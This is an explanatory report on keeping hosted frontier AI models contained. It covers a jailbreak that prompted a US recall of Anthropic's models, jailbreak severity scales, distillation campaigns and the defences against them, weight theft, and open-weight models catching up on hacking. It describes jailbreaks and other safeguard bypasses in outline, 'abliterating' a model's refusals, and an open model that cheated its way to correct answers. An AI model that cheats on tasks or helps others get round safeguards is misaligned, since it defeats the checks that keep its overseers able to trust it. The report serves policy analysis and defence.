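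The administration considered the problem far more serious. Fox Business reports that officials were concerned the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Officials also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response.

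The published evidence favors Anthropic, because it named the models it tested and the government released no technical findings. But weaker models' success on the flaws in Amazon's report doesn't rule out that the technique could get more out of Fable on other code. Anthropic was also judging its own product. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still described the severity as contested on 26 June.

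Anthropic repaired the safeguard anyway, with the classifier that stopped nearly all uses of the technique but also blocked ordinary coding more often. The repair and negotiations took 18 days, from the order to its removal. That is within the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow their imaginary developer, but Anthropic had lost all its users on the first evening.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned for users worldwide the next day.

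*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that the department set in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring back the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or if circumstances changed.

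### A recall that reached everyone

A developer can recall a hosted model within hours. In June, Anthropic received the order in the late afternoon and, before the night was over, disabled a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could have done this with DeepSeek's R1, because its weights are public. Anthropic's recall could not take back the answers users had received since Tuesday, but it stopped them from getting more.

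It also showed that a recall can cut off users unconnected to the problem that prompted it. A student in Ohio lost access to Fable because of a rule about foreigners. The Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had chosen because they were defending important software, lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks, although the reported jailbreak concerned a different product. None of them got more than an outline of the reason. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

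A narrower response might have worked, but it would not have satisfied the order, which applied to the whole model. Anthropic could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent everything related to cybersecurity there for two weeks and left the rest of Fable running. This would have depended on the classifiers recognising such requests, which the jailbreak had shown they sometimes failed to do.

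The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules were developed for goods and technical information that move between countries. When a person in France uses Fable, the weights stay where they are and only the answers cross the border. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. Reddie explains the opposing argument, which relies on the idea of a "deemed export", where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both parties are in the United States. Whether chatting with a hosted model gives someone the technology in this sense is still open to debate. He also points out that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Restrictions are therefore easier to impose on a developer that keeps control of its model.

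S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the model a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every company had to recall models over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

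That last argument is strong, because every tested safeguard has had some weakness. Officials need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify a recall, since recalling models over any jailbreak would mean recalling all of them, and never recalling one would give up the main advantage of hosting.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed one when Fable returned. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale that scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four questions:

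- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** once he has the technique, how much skill and effort does a working attack take?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can he get hold of the technique?

In the draft Anthropic published in July, assessors add up the four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had exposed a critical flaw in very widely used software, or if no fix was available in the near term.

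Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. Any scanner can detect it today, so the same output would score zero.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, has since published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Its four measures are close to Anthropic's, and each is scored from zero to three. Two make up a severity rating and the other two a likelihood rating, and these ratings combine into a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain again limits the other three measures. The highest score for capability gain means that the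 jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards, and the highest score for scope means that one technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Neither scale would have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, and that has to be established before it can be scored. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new and would be a CJS-0. If the workaround opened the model's full abilities, it would score near the top for capability gain. A scale would still have helped, because the government would have had to say which of the four scores it thought was high.

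CNAS therefore focuses more on who does the rating. It wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to run a standing process for receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and judging its severity. The response would match the findings, ranging from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to people with verified identities to cutting off public access. The government could also help protect systems attackers were likely to target.

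Unlike the others, CNAS's list of criteria includes whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange or for long tasks by an AI agent. An attacker who wants help with a whole intrusion needs one that works for long tasks. By CNAS's account, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer agentic work.

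Any rating also depends on someone reporting the jailbreak to the right people. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article by researchers who have tried to report jailbreaks, says that developers often provide no clear way to do so and that the researchers had to contact staff they knew personally. Since June, Anthropic has had an open programme for cyber jailbreaks, though it pays nothing, and the company has promised that a team will monitor its main reporting channels day and night. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks remains much more closed. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure, which seems likely given the timing. There is also a good reason for more secrecy about a technique that could help someone make a pathogen.

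### Sharing threat information

Other companies can also act on what one provider finds. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a mechanism for sharing information about threats among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members include the companies behind several of the most capable restricted models, but not xAI or the Chinese developers.

The benefits and risks of sharing information between companies depend on what they share. A description of a new jailbreak identifies no user, and each company can test its own classifiers against it. Names, payment details and network addresses help companies recognise an operator whom a competitor has banned. But if the first ban was a mistake, an innocent person could lose access to every leading model at once. They might not know why and would have to appeal to each company separately. A company therefore needs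 stronger evidence to add an account to a shared list than to ban it from its own service.

Sharing also works better with a common vocabulary. Security teams describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each known technique an identification number, so that a company can match another's report against its own logs. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity in a data set that Anthropic published fit the catalogue's categories. But the catalogue has no number for an AI system that runs a chain of attack steps and decides for itself what to do next. That behaviour made GTG-1002 unusual, so a report using only the existing numbers would leave out the most important fact about the campaign.

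After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it found significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, give officials its threat reports before publication, and let them test new safeguards. It also agreed to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June had set up. The clearinghouse could be especially useful if models find flaws faster than people can fix them, because someone would have to decide which to fix first. But a government that receives early warning of flaws and attackers can also use that information for its own operations, which might reasonably worry foreign customers.

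### What the law requires

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary. The EU has gone furthest in making some compulsory. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

The code lists possible safety measures, including filtering requests and answers, limiting API access to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first. It doesn't require monitored access, because a developer can choose other measures if they reduce the risk enough. The code is more specific about incidents, giving a signatory two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other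 serious harm to people's health, property or rights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the narrow definition covers events such as a catastrophe that has happened or a theft of weights that leads to injury, so a provider that caught an espionage campaign after a handful of intrusions would probably not have to report it.

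A company can combine the two sets of rules in one document. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on common industry practice and SB 53. It includes outside assessments before and after release, limits on unmonitored access to the weights by the developer's own staff, and deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on their severity. It also has the company publish reports on the framework and its models. METR stresses that the sample may not comply fully with either set of rules and that it doesn't think following the sample would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

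US federal rules require less. The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Axios, the order explicitly avoids a licensing system because the White House adviser David Sacks feared that licences would benefit the largest companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable and Mythos under a different law.

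As a condition of getting its models back, Anthropic must also report malicious activity to the US government, which the order had not required. This duty comes from a letter to Anthropic alone, so it does not bind competitors.

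## Copying a model that is only available through an API

The containment argument also holds only if nobody copies the model, so two of its premises are that the weights stay with the provider and that users can't rebuild the model's capability from its outputs.

Someone who wants to copy a hosted model can steal its weights, try to calculate some of them from its answers, or collect many answers and train another model to give similar ones. This last method is called distillation, and most of the recent evidence concerns it.

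### Stealing the weights

A thief with the weights could use the model like any open-weight model, without the provider's safeguards or records.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
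|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

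RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from governments.

Anthropic introduced measures to protect its model weights against non-state attackers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It introduced them as a precaution and expected the first version of them to have faults. Even if the measures work as intended, they don't protect against the agencies in the last two rows of the table. Anthropic has since built models that are much better at breaking into computer systems, so a foreign intelligence service now has more reason to steal one.

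Large weight files are harder to steal because they take longer to send out. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes. A thief could send that out in less than half an hour at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 18 days at a megabyte per second, giving the provider more time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit protects much less against an insider who can reach the hardware, and a provider whose model runs in several companies' data centres has to enforce it in all of them.

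Attackers have gained far less by calculating a model's weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using numerical details that the API returned with its answers. OpenAI and Google then restricted those details. The method did not recover the other layers, and the last layer is of little use without them.

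### How distillation works

AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team found that a small model could learn from labels produced by a larger one. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face built DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's BERT but kept 97% of its performance. In October 2024, OpenAI was still giving developers instructions for distilling its leading models through its API. American AI companies now object to competitors distilling their models without permission, usually through false accounts.

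Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at repairing software.

1. It collects programming problems of the kind it cares about.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the repaired code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.
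5. It tests the student, finds out where it is still weak, and collects more answers there.

In the fourth step, let *x* be a problem and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ the tokens of the teacher's answer up to position *t*. Training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce

−Σₜ log *p*θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The sum is small when the student assigns a high probability to each token the teacher generated. The student ends up with weights that differ from the teacher's but produce similar text.

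A developer distilling its own model can use both the text the model generates and the probabilities it gave to the tokens it did not choose. Together, these carry more information than the text alone. An API customer usually sees only the text, so a customer trying to copy the model needs that text to be as informative as possible.

Copiers want reasoning transcripts, the working that a model writes out before it answers, because they teach a student model more than the answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and training on that number gives the student model little help with the next problem. The transcript might run to thousands of tokens and show how the teacher model divided up the problem, tried an approach that failed, and checked the result. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic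 calling these transcripts the most valuable kind of data for distillation.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the good attempts. A strong teacher can write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. The student learns from its own attempts, so the copier benefits even if the student has no answers from the teacher to imitate.

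### The accusations

Anthropic published that account in February 2026. It accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

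Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. In a letter to two US senators, it said that people it linked to Alibaba's Qwen team had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). It did not accuse Alibaba of obtaining Claude's weights, source code or training data (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic vs Alibaba*).

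In its September misuse report, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | How it used Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected reasoning to train Qwen models, and got help with its own AI research |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answered its own customers with Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
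| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaned reasoning transcripts and graded training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Reworked its own users' sessions into training data |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

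These totals can't be added to the earlier ones, because the June letter and the September report cover overlapping periods. They also combine different activities. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, and each counts as an exchange whether or not anyone trained a model on it.

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers probably did not know about any of this. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person to what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi model, but the footage went to an American company.

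On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) had made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies claim these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

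Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period.

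The advisory also claims that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, an attempt by Zhipu on Fable. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

### How far to believe the figures

All these figures come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The agencies work for a government that wants to stay ahead of China. SCSP, an American think tank, also wants the United States to keep its lead, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the exchange counts as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

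Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through network addresses, account metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same people. For Moonshot, it matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that OpenAI told a congressional committee about similar activity in February, and that Google's threat researchers reported it the same month. Both companies also compete with the Chinese companies, but they had their own records to draw on.

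The accused companies have answered few of the specific claims. Before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its training data included web pages containing text written by other companies' AI. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai questions Washington's motives, interpreting a White House memo on distillation as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests, but it doesn't settle what the companies did.

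It is also somewhat awkward for an AI company to complain that others trained on its material without permission. In 2025, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). This affects how much sympathy the company deserves, but not whether its evidence is right.

It seems very likely that Chinese laboratories have distilled American models on a large scale, since three competing companies reported seeing it on their own systems. The exact counts and how much the copied data contributed to the finished models are much less certain.

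### Zhipu and Fable 5

Zhipu's campaign before the release of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 is the most informative case, because Anthropic could see the same people try models with different safeguards. Zhipu's researchers wanted a model with better cybersecurity abilities, so they turned public data on software flaws into hacking exercises and needed a strong model to solve them.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees first tried Fable 5, but its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with the work so much that they gave up on it. They then took their solutions from the leading model of another US company and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. Anthropic saw the employees choose these models expressly because they thought the models' safeguards were weaker.

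Fable's safeguards therefore worked in the sense that Zhipu got little from Fable. But Zhipu still found another model to train on, and US government testers later judged its GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity to date. A provider's defences protect a capability only if nobody, including the provider itself, sells a similar model with less protection. Anthropic still sold its older Opus model to the public.

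Fable has a similar weakness. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, when Fable 5's classifiers suspected distillation, the request went to Opus 4.8, its usual fallback. The copier therefore still got answers from Opus 4.8, the model Zhipu was collecting reasoning transcripts from that same summer.

### Making answers harder to learn from

A provider can fight distillation partly with the methods it uses against other abuse. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against all of them, and it can require identification from accounts that appear to belong to resellers. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began.

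Other defences make the answers less useful for copying a model. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic protects the full transcript. The company has also tightened the rules on moving this protected reasoning between conversations, accounts and models. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the stored reasoning from it. With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, new API accounts can no longer change certain earlier parts of a conversation. A two-stage classifier screens for requests meant to extract the full reasoning.

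Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported the first results on 12 October. Early evidence suggested that the new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times quotes the company's more specific claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". Anthropic put the false positive rate below 0.1%.

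This is a large fall, even at the lower end. However, Anthropic measured it internally and can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers switched to a method it doesn't detect, the measured total would fall even though they were still collecting data. The figure also covers only reasoning transcripts, and ordinary answers remain useful for training.

A 90% cut might also leave plenty of exchanges. If Alibaba's had fallen by that much, about 15 million would have remained for the three months, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three laboratories in February. A 99% cut, the other end of Anthropic's range, would have left about 1.5 million.

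KultureGeek also notes that a fall on Anthropic's platform doesn't show that copiers have given up or aren't using other providers. No published figures show how much traffic moved elsewhere after the October measures, but Zhipu's switch during its earlier campaign makes it reasonable to expect that some did.

### What the defences cost customers

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer. This is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that legitimate customers can be blocked too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a business that sends a million requests a month would have about 1,000 blocked by mistake, and might have to pay for them. Several developers have had to rewrite software that relied on the old handling of conversations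 and reasoning.

Customers who can read a model's full reasoning can sometimes see where an answer went wrong. This is harder when the provider shows only a summary, which may leave out the faulty step.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. Giving up that revenue makes the effort more credible, although a company also has good commercial reasons to turn away a competitor that is trying to copy its product. Clubic adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new copying methods.

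The three agencies recommend better detection and more sharing of information between companies. They also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the collected data is less useful. Unlike a block, a subtle change doesn't show the copier which attempts the provider has noticed.

Secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers is a poor defence for a model that people rely on. If the provider mistook a security engineer's work for distillation, she might install a faulty fix on a hospital's server, and she couldn't appeal because she wouldn't know her answers had been made worse. Anthropic gave up its hidden limits on Fable 5 after similar objections. An open refusal is fairer to honest users, and a provider that wants to spoil a copier's data should at least be much more certain that the user is copying the model than it would need to be to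 block them.

### How much a copy can inherit

The best public experiment on how well distillation works comes from DeepSeek, which used its own model as the teacher. For its 2025 report on R1, the company fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of which involved reasoning. One of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, it solved only 47%.

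Distillation was therefore cheaper and better for a model of that size. The 800,000 examples it used are also few compared with the reported campaigns. The Jet Night supplier in Google's report made about 500,000 calls in eight hours. At that pace, collecting 800,000 answers would take about 13 hours, and a ban within two hours would limit the total to about 125,000.

The experiment probably overstates what an outside copier could achieve, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and could choose the best examples. Customers of a closed model now mostly get summaries of its reasoning.

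In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested. It also found that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which it says improves performance on nearly every task.

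If that is right, blocking dangerous questions does not stop a dangerous ability from spreading. The copier can use harmless questions about mathematics and code to improve their own model's reasoning, and that model's knowledge of biology may come from its earlier training. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, and DeepSeek's result shows that reasoning transfers well.

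A student model doesn't acquire safeguards such as classifiers and account checks, because they run outside the teacher model and can't be learned from its answers. The student might learn to refuse some requests if its training examples include refusals, but a copier has little reason to include them. Many of the laboratories accused of copying publish their models' weights, so a capability copied through millions of exchanges can then reach people who could never have copied it themselves.

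### What the copier has to supply

A student model needs much more than the teacher's answers. Before distillation, a developer trains a base model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge of language and the world. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (a figure assumed for illustration), they would total about 300 billion tokens, or one-fiftieth of V3's training data.

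Training and reinforcement learning also take computing power. In February, Anthropic wrote that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, as part of its argument for export controls. It has also claimed that distillation lets a laboratory acquire powerful capabilities at a fraction of the cost. These claims are in slight tension, but both can be true because the original cost is so large that even a fraction of it is expensive.

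Using the outputs well is also difficult. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's outputs made the student model worse, because the new examples interact with the rest of the training data in ways that are hard to predict. On this view, working out how to use the outputs is a research problem, and the Chinese laboratories are probably doing original work on it.

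DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiment that distillation is economical and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed mostly before the distillation that the agencies describe. SCSP estimates the gap from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the earliest campaigns had begun by late 2024, and that several Chinese companies were distilling heavily during 2025, when the gap widened.

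This doesn't show that distillation contributed little. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without the later ones. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering has made real gains, but says that convergence on benchmarks can't distinguish those gains from copied progress. Just Security's narrower claim, that engineering alone does not explain the Chinese companies' apparent efficiency, fits the evidence well. Nothing the agencies or the companies have published fully supports the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development.

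### Who could rebuild the capability?

A company with a good base model, chips and skilled researchers can use the outputs of another company's model to get closer to that model's capabilities, sooner and at lower cost than it could without them. For a large laboratory, then, the premise that outputs don't let users rebuild the capability is false, or at least much too strong.

A small group can download an open-weight base model that somebody else paid to train, as DeepSeek did with Qwen, and fine-tune it with a tiny share of the computing power needed to create it. As free base models improve, the group has to supply less itself. It would still have trouble matching the best closed models, because a small model can't learn to do everything that the large model it copies can do.

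The premise holds up better for capabilities that the provider sells only to vetted users. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Distillers need many answers, and a restricted model has few accounts through which to collect them unnoticed. The protection is incomplete because vetted security teams run automated searches that send huge numbers of requests, and a thief with one of their keys could hide distillation requests among them.

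Copiers have instead targeted generally available models. Alibaba's campaign targeted Claude models weaker than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic warned in its June letter that the campaign could still help Qwen approach Mythos Preview's abilities. A model trained only to imitate those weaker models would struggle to surpass them, but the reasoning it picks up also gives a laboratory a better starting point for its own reinforcement learning. Restricting a model to vetted users probably delays the copying of its most dangerous abilities, and the delay shrinks once the provider, or a competitor with weaker safeguards, sells similar abilities to everyone.

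## What restriction achieves when open models catch up

The last premise of the containment argument is that no equally capable model is available elsewhere without controls. This was probably true of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) that nearly matched Mythos Preview on one demanding test of that ability. Anthropic's restrictions had kept the ability scarce for about five months. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how much harm an uncontrolled model would have done in that time and how many flaws defenders fixed.

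### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up identity checks, records, bans and recalls. This loss is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in July 2026.

Once a model's weights are published, the only safeguards that remain are those inside the weights, mainly training to refuse harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3 conducted for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026)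 reports that the researchers also altered the model itself to make an "abliterated" version, which had weaker refusals but kept most of its normal abilities.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a reason to find fault, but other testers had similar results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks that the security firm Irregular asked it to carry out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI retried until it complied. CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

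Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to repair much of the world's software.

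### How long is the lag?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag for an open model by subtracting the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well from the open model's release date. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the general ability of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier.

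The research organisation Epoch AI calculated an average instead, using its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This method favours the open model, which counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

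AISI's figures are more relevant to the containment argument because they concern hacking. On 70 short tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or exploiting a website, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated computer networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

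Two newer estimates cover GLM-5.3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

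| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2026), May | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
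| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| NIST, September | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag for GLM-5.2 ranges from 3.4 to almost 7 months depending on the test, so the table can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI has better evidence that the lag has shrunk in cybersecurity. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, though it did that testing internally. On general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

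### Why benchmarks can misstate the danger

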